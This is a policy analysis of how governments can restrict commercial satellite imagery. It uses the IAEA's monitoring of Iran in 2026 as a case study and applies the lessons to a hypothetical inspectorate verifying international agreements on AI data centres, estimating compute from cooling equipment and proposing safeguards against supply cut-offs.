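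The war in Afghanistan made the problem more obvious. Onoda and Rama list shutter control among the main challenges for the IAEA, along with the need for information that is independent of any state's national interest. Their example of shutter control was partly wrong, since the Pentagon had bought the images of Afghanistan without issuing an order, but the effect on other customers was similar. They called for an international policy on distributing satellite data to help organisations that check compliance with treaties, but states have not agreed on one.

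The IAEA's unit started in the same year that the Pentagon bought up those images, and supply stayed limited for years afterwards. *Detection via Persistence*, a paper by Haddal, Ohlinger and colleagues from a US national laboratory and BlackSky, reports that large companies such as GeoEye and DigitalGlobe dominated the market from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s and could photograph a given site about once a week. It adds that the US government's main suppliers were often oversubscribed, charged high prices and delivered slowly.

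Blix's advice has proved sounder than the hope of unrestricted sales. Governments have found several ways to restrict images without the formal power that worried Onoda and Rama, but there are now enough suppliers to give the IAEA a choice, which the war of 2026 tested.

### Did the 2026 withholding reach the IAEA?

The agency needed images of Iran more than ever that year. Iran had suspended cooperation in July 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and inspectors had not returned to those sites. Newsday reported that the IAEA turned to commercial images because it had no direct access. DW reported that the agency's surveillance now relied mainly on satellites.

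The agency's June report gives dates for some of what its analysts saw. Two later statements, one by Director General Rafael Grossi and one by an unnamed diplomat, extend that record into the period when Planet was withholding images indefinitely.

| Date | What the IAEA had seen | Planet's policy on images of Iran |
|---|---|---|
| By 6 February | Regular vehicle traffic at the Isfahan tunnels | No special restriction |
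| 3 March | Damaged entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant | No delay yet |
| 29 March | Severe damage to the heavy water plant at Khondab | 14-day delay |
| By 28 April | Effects of the latest air strikes (Grossi) | Indefinite withholding |
| By 4 June | No movement at Isfahan or Natanz since the war began (diplomat) | Indefinite withholding |

The observation of 29 March is the most informative. Iran had told the IAEA that the heavy water plant was attacked on 27 March, so the IAEA's picture was at most two days old. Under Planet's ordinary rules at the time, the IAEA would have waited about two weeks for it. Either the IAEA had another supplier or Planet had made an exception.

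Another supplier seems more likely. Airbus was selling images of Iran during the war, and its only comment to the Columbia Journalism Review about its policy for the region was that it complied with sanctions, export controls and other rules. The supplier could also have been Vantor, which wrote in early March that its satellites had recorded rebuilding at several Iranian nuclear and missile sites. Vantor's restrictions depended partly on who the customer was, and it could have decided that the IAEA was a safe one. A free Sentinel image might have been enough to show severe damage to a large plant, though the agency's report describes the source as commercially available.

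The evidence for the months after 4 April is weaker. The Director General told the Associated Press on 28 April, in an interview carried by Asharq Al-Awsat (*Grossi*), that the agency had images of the strikes' effects and that "we continue to get information". He did not say when the images were taken, and the information could have come from any source.

According to the diplomat cited in Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*, the IAEA had detected "no more movement" at Isfahan and Natanz since the start of the war, judging from satellite images. The agency must have had pictures from the spring to say this in June. If "movement" meant vehicles, like the traffic it had reported in February, the pictures were also fairly sharp, because a truck is too small to make out in a Sentinel image.

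The IAEA therefore probably kept a supply of sharp images throughout. But none of these accounts names a supplier, and the June report does not mention the withholding. No public source appears to establish whether US operators cut the agency off, exempted it from their restrictions or released images to it case by case. The agency might also have received images from member states in those months, since the diplomat did not say the pictures were commercial.

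The diplomat's remark that there was "no movement" is good evidence that the uranium stayed where it was if the IAEA was getting several sharp images of each tunnel entrance a day. It is weaker evidence if the agency had lost its US suppliers and was getting only one or two images a week, because trucks could have come and gone between images. A reader of the report cannot tell which was the case, because the agency does not say how many images it based its conclusion on.

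Even a perfect supply of imagery would have left the main questions open, because satellite images cannot show what is inside a tunnel. In June the IAEA could not state the size, composition or location of Iran's stock of enriched uranium, which had included 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent. It also did not know exactly where one declared enrichment plant at Isfahan was. In November it was "increasingly concerned" about that plant, which Iran had still not let it inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

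### Other international buyers

Shin and colleagues name two other international users of commercial images, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the UN panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Less is public about how either bought images than about how the IAEA buys them.

The OPCW may depend less on satellite images. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member state can demand an inspection of any site in another, although none has ever done so. Chemical work also tends to be harder to recognise from above, since a plant that makes pesticides can look much like one that makes weapons. Images are therefore more useful to the OPCW for deciding where to inspect than as a substitute for inspection.

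The North Korea panel had no inspectors and no access to the country, so it relied more on images. It bought commercial pictures of ports and nuclear sites and combined them in its reports with photographs supplied by member states. The panel still had access to imagery when Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in March 2024, and it stopped work at the end of April.

The European Union Satellite Centre, or SatCen, is in a stronger position than either because it works for governments. SatCen's *Annual Report 2025* describes it as an agency of the EU's common foreign, security and defence policy. It analyses commercial images, has access to images from member states' military satellites, and does not have to persuade a state it is investigating that it is neutral. It has also supported international missions, including the European observers who monitored the ceasefire in eastern Ukraine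 before 2022, though Russia could point out that this support came from governments friendly to Ukraine.

A field exercise in March 2023 shows what an international body can expect as an ordinary customer for satellite imagery. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research simulated an inspection to confirm that a military site held no nuclear warheads. Once the inspectors named the site, the host had to stop certain vehicles from entering or leaving until the inspectors arrived, which could take 2 to 12 hours. The organisers wanted satellites to watch the site during this lockdown, and Open Nuclear Network, a non-profit in Vienna, ordered the imagery.

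The group approached six commercial providers, but only two could offer suitable times, particularly for the lockdown. Cloud spoiled every high-resolution optical image taken before and during the inspection, so the group had to check the site plan against an older Planet image with a GSD of 3 metres. ICEYE's radar satellites delivered two images during the lockdown, at 14:12 and 20:56. The second appeared to show a vehicle moving on an exit ramp, which might have been a violation under the exercise's rules. A clear optical image with a GSD of 0.5 metres arrived the day after the inspection.

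No government interfered with these orders. The providers were busy or the sky was cloudy. Shin and colleagues explain that operators usually decide in the week before a satellite pass which orders to fill, and that even customers who pay for priority don't normally get a guarantee. An inspectorate that needs a picture within a particular six-hour window should therefore order from several companies and include radar imagery.

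A customer that can wait does much better. In May 2018 Haddal and colleagues ordered 33 images of an industrial plant under construction, from seven providers over two weeks. They received 26, or 79 per cent, on average within two days of collection. They could follow cranes, trucks and buses at the plant, and six images taken within 25 hours showed workers' transport coming and going. The conditions were favourable, because a satellite company placed the orders, but the test suggests that an inspectorate following a building site for months can tolerate losing one order in five.

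## What would an inspectorate lose if it were refused imagery of AI facilities?

An inspectorate refused images of AI data centres would lose its best independent way to tell when someone is building a large site and roughly how much power the site can use. It would lose no information about the chips inside or what they compute, because images don't show those. The harm would depend on how long the refusal lasted and which state hosted the site. No such inspectorate exists, but researchers already track AI data centres with commercial images, and their work gives a fair idea of what an inspectorate could do with and without imagery.

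### What an analyst can see

A finished AI data centre is fairly easy to recognise in a sharp image. The *Methodology* for a public database run by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, lists three features that together distinguish one from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the buildings or on their roofs, rows of backup diesel generators along the walls, and a substation connecting the site to the grid. A warehouse of the same size usually has only trucks and loading areas around its edges, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

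These two sources also indicate the ground sample distance (GSD) that each observation needs.

| GSD | What an analyst can make out |
|---|---|
| 10 m (free Sentinel-2 images) | Cleared land, large new buildings, progress on their roofs |
| 50 cm or sharper | Substations, gas turbines, rows of backup generators, cooling towers |
| 30 cm or sharper | The number of fans on each cooling unit |
| 3.5 m, thermal | Probably heat from roofs, cooling equipment and substations |

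The number of fans matters most for estimating a site's power, and counting them requires the sharpest images on sale. A fan one metre across is about three pixels wide in an image with 30-centimetre pixels. Few companies sell such images, so the fan count is the first observation an inspectorate would lose if it lost its main supplier. US operators could not supply such images of a data centre in Israel, because they may not sell images of that country sharper than 0.4 metres.

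Images are especially good for checking what a builder says about its progress. In October 2024 the Emirati company Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman. The Federation of American Scientists found a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before that shows the outline of the site and disturbed soil, so the claim was true. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows that the builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but an inspectorate that relied on its press releases would have thought the steel was complete about four months too early.

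### What the roof hides

An image cannot show which chips are in a building, who uses them or what they are computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. They estimated that AI then accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' power use.

At some sites, imagery doesn't even show the cooling equipment. Epoch reports that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as builders pack more power into each building.

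Once a site is running, little changes on the outside. Cars in the car park show that staff are at work, but not whether the chips are in use. Thermal images might help to show this. On 30 March 2026, SatVu launched a satellite with a thermal resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the satellite could probably detect useful heat signatures at data centres, but has not yet tested this.

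A satellite image can show a facility's floor layout only during the brief period before the roof goes on. From the layout, an analyst may be able to estimate how many rows of equipment the building will hold. At Ajman, the foundations were visible in April 2025 and much of the roof was on by mid-November. If collection had been banned during those months, no later image could have shown the layout.

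### Counting fans to estimate megawatts

Epoch turns such observations into estimates of computing capacity. It usually learns of a site from company announcements, the news or social media, then looks for it in satellite images. It buys most of its sharp images through the reseller SkyWatch, from operators such as Vantor and Airbus, and uses free Sentinel-2 images to date land clearing and construction. Many of the close-ups in its guide come from Vexcel, which photographs the ground from aircraft, so an inspectorate could not count on similar aerial images in a country that closed its airspace.

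The calculation rests on the fact that nearly all the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. Epoch compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can handle, given its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. It then estimates a site's IT power, the capacity available to the computing hardware, as follows:

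IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. Its model estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit document implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts, which is within 1% of the estimate.

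Epoch estimates computing capacity by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment. If Epoch doesn't know which chips a site has, it infers them from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. The image therefore supplies only part of the estimate, and the rest comes from sales data.

Epoch AI finds that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. The table applies that margin to the three largest sites Epoch tracks, as listed in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). All three are in the United States.

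| Site | Estimated IT power, November 2026 | Range within a factor of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 741–1,452 MW |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 676–1,324 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 589–1,154 MW |

The ranges overlap so much that the true order of the three sites could be different. If an agreement capped sites at 1,000 megawatts, estimates this imprecise could not establish whether any of the three exceeded the cap. They would work much better with a cap of 300 megawatts, which all three clearly exceed. The cap would also have to allow for growth, since Epoch expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

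Larger errors happen when an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It corrects such mistakes by checking images against permits, company statements and chip counts. For Abilene, it had six sources, which put the total power of each building between 139 and 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147. Without images, Epoch would still have an estimate for Abilene, but it would have much less evidence for sites whose owners and local authorities publish nothing.

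Even with all these sources, Epoch estimates that its database covered only 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 per cent. Much of the rest may be in sites smaller than 100 megawatts, which are harder to find.

### What the AI verification proposals ask of satellites

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals from research groups for how states could verify an agreement on AI. Six of them include satellite surveillance as a way to detect undeclared sites.

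They think satellites can do this reliably only for sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A site that size typically uses large cooling towers, which are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. There is little evidence for the 10-megawatt limit. Most of it comes from one researcher's image classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it.

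Satellites cannot reliably find sites as small as the strictest proposals would restrict. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban anyone from keeping the computing power of more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The smallest site that satellites can reliably find holds about 600 times that limit.

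The gap may widen as chips become more efficient, because a 10-megawatt building will then hold more computing power. A state could also split its chips between buildings. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each might together do the work of one site with 100,000. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips from the factory onwards, which is easier because so few companies make them, instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

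Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also give satellites a minor role. They propose six largely independent ways to verify an agreement:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
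- the work of national intelligence agencies

Baker and colleagues list satellite imagery among the supplements to these six because a state could evade it, such as by building underground. But trying to hide from satellites could also expose the state. For example, few companies know how to build a data centre underwater, and their employees might talk.

If all six methods worked, an inspectorate could probably do without images of declared sites, because its inspectors could count the chips themselves instead of the cooling fans. However, most of these methods need the host's cooperation. A government that wanted to break the agreement could expel the inspectors and their devices, much as Iran kept the IAEA away from its bombed nuclear sites after June 2025. The inspectorate would then be left with whistleblowers, whom the government would try to silence, and whatever intelligence other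 states chose to share. Images would be one of the few kinds of evidence it could still obtain for itself. Baker and colleagues are right that satellites prove little on their own, but an inspectorate that had lost access would rely on them as much more than a "supplement".

These proposals say little about who controls the supply of imagery. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out that commercial satellites with sub-metre resolution could identify cooling units and the movement of computing equipment. It still classes satellite imagery as a "national technical means", a method that a state can use without anyone's permission. That is true of a state with its own satellites, but an inspectorate would be buying from companies that need a licence. The paper suggests that states promise not to interfere with such monitoring, and the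 draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues includes such a promise. Like the US-Soviet promise of 1972, it would protect a state's own satellites but would not clearly cover orders placed with companies.

Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal and commercial barriers, but warn that these could limit verification before the technology does. The Federation of American Scientists is more optimistic. It recommends satellite imagery for future AI agreements and writes that satellites pass often enough that images "could always be purchased". When the federation published this, Planet had already begun to restrict images of the United Arab Emirates, the location of one of the federation's two case studies.

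### Six days, two weeks, four months

Large AI sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). The table compares some real interruptions with a fast 12-month build.

| Interruption | Share of a 12-month build | What an inspectorate would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days (Ukraine's portal access, 2025) | 2% | About as much as in a cloudy week |
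| 14 days (Planet's delay, March 2026) | 4% | Recent deliveries and removals |
| 118 days (Planet's oldest withheld images, 9 March to 5 July 2026) | 32% | A whole stage of construction |
| Permanent refusal | 100% | Everything too small for free images |

A 14-day delay hardly matters for tracking construction, but it is long enough for somebody to remove chips from a building before inspectors arrive. A small cluster fits in one container, which a single truck could move overnight. To see such a move, an inspectorate would need several images a day and very quick delivery, which few customers get even without government interference.

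A gap of four months is much more serious. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes how that site changed over about four months, from February to 22 June 2026. By June there were extensive earthworks, several levelled building pads and structural work on the main halls. An inspectorate that saw only the February image would not have known that the main buildings were going up.

The company xAI says it built its first Colossus site, in Memphis, in 122 days, almost exactly the length of Planet's gap. According to Epoch AI, the site reached the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips on 2 September 2024, so work would have started in early May. The comparison is slightly misleading, because xAI put its chips in an existing factory and did not have to clear land or put up the main building. But a state that wanted to avoid attention might well do the same. The main signs from above would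 be the new cooling equipment, turbines and substation, and an inspectorate would see them only after the gap ended.

An inspectorate that was refused imagery and so discovered a site late could still count the equipment and estimate the site's power, but it would have lost up to four months in which to object. Whether that matters depends on what the agreement forbids. If it limits the size of a site, late discovery may be good enough, because the owner can be made to switch chips off. If it forbids large training runs, the owner may already have completed one.

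A rough calculation shows how quickly that could happen. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would prohibit training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Epoch rates an H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose that a site has 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, and uses 40 per cent of their capacity:

10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 125,000 seconds, or about 35 hours

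The site could pass the limit in a day and a half and reach about nine times the limit during a 14-day delay. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷ operations. A site with 100,000 H100s would need about 145 days to reach that, so a four-month gap would cover most of the run.

Even a perfect supply of images would not have revealed the run, since a building looks the same whatever its chips are computing. Images help against such a violation only if they reveal the site before the chips start running. The inspectorate therefore needs them most during construction and can tolerate longer gaps afterwards.

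### If the licensing state hosts the site

The next three cases are hypothetical, because no AI inspectorate exists yet. They assume the United States is the licensing state, because its rules and behaviour are the best documented.

Suppose first that the inspectorate wants a new image of a site in Texas. The US government might refuse because it is breaking the agreement or using the site for a secret military project. It might also have a more respectable reason, such as keeping the exact position of generators and substations from somebody who wants to attack them.

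The US government would have stronger motives than legal grounds for restricting the imagery. The Secretary of Defense could invoke national security to request a limited-operations directive, but the directive would not bind satellites whose images have foreign equivalents. Much of the imagery the inspectorate needs is probably exempt, because French, Israeli and Chinese satellites all take images sharp enough for an analyst to count cooling fans. The Secretary of State could instead cite the country's international obligations, but that argument would be awkward if the AI agreement were itself one of those obligations.

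The government would more likely ask operators to withhold the images, as it did for the Middle East in 2026. It could also use its contracts, particularly if Congress passes the House Intelligence Committee's proposal on "sensitive imagery". Operators sometimes restrict images of US territory, and the New York Times found gaps in imagery of an air force base in California, but there is no sign yet that they have restricted images of data centres. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* includes a Vantor image of a site in Shackelford County, Texas, taken on 14 April 2026, ten days after Planet told customers it would withhold images of the Middle East indefinitely.

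The inspectorate would still have plenty of other evidence. American data centres normally need air quality permits for their backup generators, and many local governments publish these permits online. A permit can give the number and capacity of the generators, and sometimes includes the building plans. Memphis's utility published an annotated satellite image showing two of the substations for the Colossus data centre and the power each could supply.

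The Memphis site also shows that aircraft can provide overhead imagery. The authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a specially commissioned flight in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

Permits are imperfect evidence because they describe plans, which change, and because backup generator capacity is an increasingly poor guide to the power of the largest sites. Still, the US government would have to silence many local officials, utilities and journalists to hide a gigawatt site in the country. It could more easily hide a smaller site on a military base, where few of these people have access, so losing satellite imagery would hurt the inspectorate most in cases like that.

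### If an ally hosts it

The best current example is a site in Abu Dhabi that should have 1,000 megawatts of IT power and the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026). The Emirati company G42 will probably own the chips, and OpenAI will use them. If the site broke an agreement, the Emirati and US governments would both be embarrassed, so both would have a motive to keep images of it off the market. The United States might also withhold images simply because the UAE, a close partner, had asked it to.

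Imagery can be refused for reasons unrelated to AI. During the war with Iran, Planet restricted images of the Gulf states, including the Emirates. Sites there were in real danger. Planet images published with *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) show Dubai's Jebel Ali port before and after an Iranian attack. Nothing suggests that anyone was trying to hide a data centre, but an inspectorate that relied on Planet would still have lost its recent images of data centres there. It would also have had little basis for accusing Washington of obstructing an AI agreement.

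The legal grounds for restricting imagery are also broader than for a site in the United States. A directive can protect US forces stationed nearby or foreign policy, which could easily include relations with an ally. The exemption for images with foreign equivalents would still apply. The US government would probably make a request again rather than issue a directive, since a request was enough in April 2026.

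Without imagery, an inspectorate would have less evidence in Abu Dhabi than in Texas. Epoch bases its timeline for Abu Dhabi on satellite images, company disclosures and the availability of chips, and does not mention permits. As Ajman showed, company announcements in the Emirates can be wrong by months. Data on chips would be more useful. Reported export agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year for the site, and export records could show how many had arrived. But the US government, which in this case has refused the images, also holds those records.

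The inspectorate could still use Sentinel-2 to see when new halls went up, and it could order sharper images from Airbus or a Chinese company. A Chinese operator would have no obvious reason to protect an American project in the Gulf. The American and host governments would certainly question its images, though they could settle the dispute by releasing better ones.

### If a rival hosts it

Washington would usually want the world to see a suspicious data centre in China, so it would have little reason to refuse an inspectorate the images. But it might withhold them while it negotiated with Beijing, much as it cut off Ukraine's access during a dispute about other things. It might also withhold them if it was planning sabotage and did not want the target to know who was watching, or if it had accused China of building a secret AI site and the images showed an ordinary warehouse.

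US law would permit a refusal in such cases on the same security or foreign policy grounds, with the same exemption for images available elsewhere. China could stop its own companies from selling images of the site and try to hide the site itself. Epoch notes that substations in China are often inside buildings, which hides one of the three features analysts look for. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state making a serious effort might conceal even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though larger sites would be harder to hide.

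The inspectorate would probably have the least other evidence in China. It could not expect to find local permits online or to charter a plane. Estimates of China's total stock of AI chips would help, but they would not show where the chips were. Whistleblowers would run much greater risks than in Memphis. Foreign intelligence agencies might know a good deal, but most work for governments that China distrusts.

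Outsiders can still learn something about Chinese sites. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces an Airbus image of an Alibaba data centre in Zhangjiakou, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's data centre at Horinger. Airbus could keep selling such images if US operators stopped, unless France also objected.

Imagery would thus matter most in China, where a US refusal is least likely. The allied site is more worrying, because the US government would have a motive to refuse and the inspectorate would have few permits or local reports to use instead. If the inspectorate depended on US suppliers, it might detect violations by US rivals more readily than those by US allies, even if both broke the agreement equally often. China could then reasonably complain that the inspections were one-sided, even though every image used was genuine.

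## What would make an inspectorate's supply of imagery harder to cut off?

An inspectorate could guard against most interruptions quite cheaply by signing contracts in advance with operators in several countries and keeping its own copies of the images it buys. Neither measure helps much if all the governments that license good suppliers want to hide the same site. In that case, the inspectorate would need a promise from those governments not to cut off its supply, or satellites of its own. France proposed an international agency with its own satellites in 1978, but the plan failed, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union opposed it.

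### Suppliers in several licensing states

An inspectorate with contracts in the United States, France and South Korea could send its order to the French and South Korean operators if the US government restricted the American ones. This gets around any control that applies only to one country's companies, such as a US directive, the limit on sharp images of Israel or a quiet request from Washington. It also makes an exclusive purchase harder, because the buyer has to make a deal with every operator.

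How well buying imagery from suppliers in three states protects an inspectorate depends on whether the governments refuse for the same reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that each government refuses 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All three would then refuse at once 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008), or about three days a year.

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a war in which the three are allies, makes all of them refuse 10 per cent of the time. Each state still refuses 20 per cent of the time in total, so it must refuse for its own reasons during about 11 per cent of the remaining time. The chance that all three refuse becomes:

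0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101

The inspectorate would now get no imagery on about 37 days a year, almost 13 times as many as before, although no single state has become less reliable.

| Number of licensing states | All refuse, if their reasons are unconnected | All refuse, if a shared cause accounts for 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.0% |

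When interruptions share a cause, adding a second state helps a good deal, but a third and fourth hardly help at all. Losing imagery 10 per cent of the time isn't far-fetched, since one gap as long as Planet's 118 days every three years comes to about 11 per cent. Such a gap also does more harm than the same number of days scattered over three years.

An inspectorate should therefore consider what its suppliers' governments have in common before it considers how many suppliers it has. The IAEA's known commercial sources are in the United States and four allied countries, so a dispute between Washington and its rivals could affect all of them. A Chinese supplier would help with a site in Abu Dhabi, and a French or American one with a site in China. But sanctions could prevent the inspectorate from paying the Chinese supplier, and the accused state may reject the images.

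Separate contracts can also supply images from the same satellite, because operators and resellers sell one another's images. A supplier in Europe may be a US company, which needs a US licence wherever it works. The contract should therefore name the operator and the licensing state for each image.

Buying from several suppliers adds little to the cost of imagery. One reseller charges $300 for the smallest order of a new 50 cm image, so ordering the same site from three suppliers with similar prices would cost $900. Staff time would probably cost more, since somebody has to negotiate each contract and obtain permits, such as Germany's collective permit for repeated sensitive orders, before a crisis starts. The inspectorate could also ask each operator to explain every missed order as far as the law allows. If a government stopped a sale, however, the operator would owe at most a refund, because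 no contract can make a company break its licence.

### Images bought before they are needed

Some restrictions apply to images that have already been taken. Planet's policy of April 2026 covered images taken since 9 March, and the Pentagon's contract for Afghanistan covered images taken almost four weeks before it began. Neither could affect copies that customers already had. An inspectorate that regularly buys images of important sites and stores them on its own computers keeps them even if the operator removes them from its catalogue.

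The IAEA's planners thought early on about storing images. The blueprint Andersson wrote for SKI, the Swedish nuclear inspectorate, includes an image database in the unit's workflow, along with buying images and matching them to map coordinates.

Suppose an inspectorate follows 200 sites and buys one new 50 cm image of each every month. At $300 an order, this costs 200 × 12 × $300 = $720,000 a year, plus analysts' salaries. Sharper images would cost more, but the inspectorate could save them for important moments, such as just before a data centre's roof goes on.

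A stored baseline also makes free images more useful during an interruption. A bright patch in a 10-metre Sentinel image could be many things. If a sharp image from two months earlier shows bare ground beside a finished hall, an analyst can reasonably guess that the patch is new construction. When sharp images become available again, the analyst can compare them with the baseline and list what has changed, but not the order in which the changes happened.

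Baselines don't show anything that came and went during the gap, such as a truck that removed chips. They also cover only the sites the inspectorate thought to photograph. Surveys of whole regions, like Planet's daily 3-metre images, would partly solve this, since analysts could look back at a place nobody had suspected at the time.

The inspectorate needs the right to keep the images after the contract ends and to show them to its member states. Viewing images on an operator's website does not normally give the inspectorate either right.

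### A direct downlink

With a direct downlink, the satellite transmits images straight to the customer's own antenna instead of the operator's. A government can no longer cut the customer off by closing a portal, as the United States did to Ukraine. The operator also has less opportunity to withhold images after taking them. Planet, for example, kept photographing Iran while withholding the images, so a customer with a direct downlink might have received them if the company had left the link on.

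The cost of a receiving station is hard to estimate. In 1981, UN experts calculated that one would cost $6–8 million to build and about $2 million a year to run (Dorn, *Peacekeeping Satellites*, 1987). US consumer prices have roughly quadrupled since 1981, which would make the building cost $24–32 million today, though electronics have become much cheaper. Australia planned to spend A$500 million, then about US$380 million, on a defence project whose first phase was direct access to commercial satellites, according to Army Technology's *Australia invests $380.4m in space-based ISR capabilities*. That sum covered the whole project, so an inspectorate that wanted only an antenna and a contract should pay far less.

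One antenna cannot receive images from everywhere as the satellite takes them. Vantor's newest satellites orbit 518 km up, where each is above the horizon only for places within about 2,500 km of the point below it. Abu Dhabi is about 4,200 km from Vienna, so a satellite would have to store an image of Abu Dhabi until it came within range of an antenna in Vienna, which could take hours. More stations would shorten the wait, but each would need permission from its host country.

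A direct downlink also leaves the licensing state's main powers intact. A US company that still decides what its satellite collects is the operator under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), whoever owns the antenna. If the satellite is in Tier 2 or 3, the US government could therefore issue a directive ordering the company not to take the picture.

### A treaty duty not to restrict sales

A treaty could bar licensing states from interfering with the inspectorate's orders. The nearest precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their defences against nuclear missiles. Each side relied on its own "national technical means", such as satellite reconnaissance, rather than letting in the other's inspectors, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains.

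Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) allowed each party to use the national technical means "at its disposal" to check that the other complied. Each party promised not to interfere with the other's means or impede them through deliberate concealment.

This promise would not have protected an order for commercial images. It covered only means that belonged to a party or were at its disposal, and an international inspectorate was not a party. The treaty also concerned interference with the means themselves, such as attacking a satellite or jamming its signals, whereas a government that stops a company from selling an image leaves the satellite working normally.

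The history of the promise also explains why it would be difficult to repeat. Dorn recounts that the Soviet Union denounced US reconnaissance satellites at the UN as illegal espionage until September 1963, when its delegate dropped the complaint, apparently because the Soviet Union now had reconnaissance satellites too. When the two countries signed the ABM Treaty nine years later, each had something to lose if the other broke the promise. An inspectorate has no images to withhold from Washington or Beijing in return, so other member states would have to apply the pressure.

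A useful clause would name the inspectorate's commercial orders and forbid governments from blocking or delaying them by directive, licence condition, exclusive purchase or informal request. The ban on requests would matter most, since the US government relied on a request in 2026. It would also be the hardest to enforce, because a company could follow official "guidance" and say the decision was its own.

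States could make an inspectorate's supply of imagery harder to cut off by requiring operators, as a condition of their licences, to fill its orders. An operator that refused would then be in breach of its licence, no matter who had asked it to refuse. US licensees already have a similar duty to offer governments images of their own territory.

Governments would reasonably want a wartime exception to protect their troops. An agreement on data centres could make this exception quite narrow, because data centres don't move. States could exempt a list of sites from all restrictions, or allow a delay of a few days in supplying images if troops were nearby. However, the list would cover only known sites, and the inspectorate would also need images of undeclared sites.

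The duty would cost almost nothing, but would last only as long as governments were willing to keep it. Either party could leave the ABM Treaty on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001 and left on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Six months' notice would at least give an inspectorate time to stock up on images and find other suppliers.

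### Notice of an interruption, and an inspection to answer it

A treaty could also require any state that restricts sales to tell the inspectorate immediately which area it has restricted and for how long. The inspectorate would then not have to guess whether it had failed to get an image because of cloud, other customers or a government.

This also has partial precedents. Under Article XIII of the ABM Treaty, a joint commission considered cases of unintended interference with national technical means. In 1982, scientists met in Versailles at a meeting held under Pugwash, a movement that brings together scientists from rival states. Dorn reports that they drew up rules for a shared satellite system, including one that its operator should be prepared to tell the UN Secretary-General about any outside interference.

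Since notice of an interruption does not replace the missing images, a stronger rule would let the inspectorate visit the affected sites if the interruption lasted longer than, say, five days. A state that withheld images of its own data centre would then open the site to inspection, so it would have much less reason to withhold them. Inspectors can also count the chips inside during a visit.

The five-day limit is invented, and a real one would be a compromise. Someone could empty a small site in one night, so a long limit would leave time to remove the evidence. If the limit were very short, a busy week or a technical fault could trigger an inspection. Operators would have to certify whether the weather, their own decision or a government had caused each missed imagery order. Canada's law could hinder this, since it lets ministers forbid a company to reveal the substance of a government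 order.

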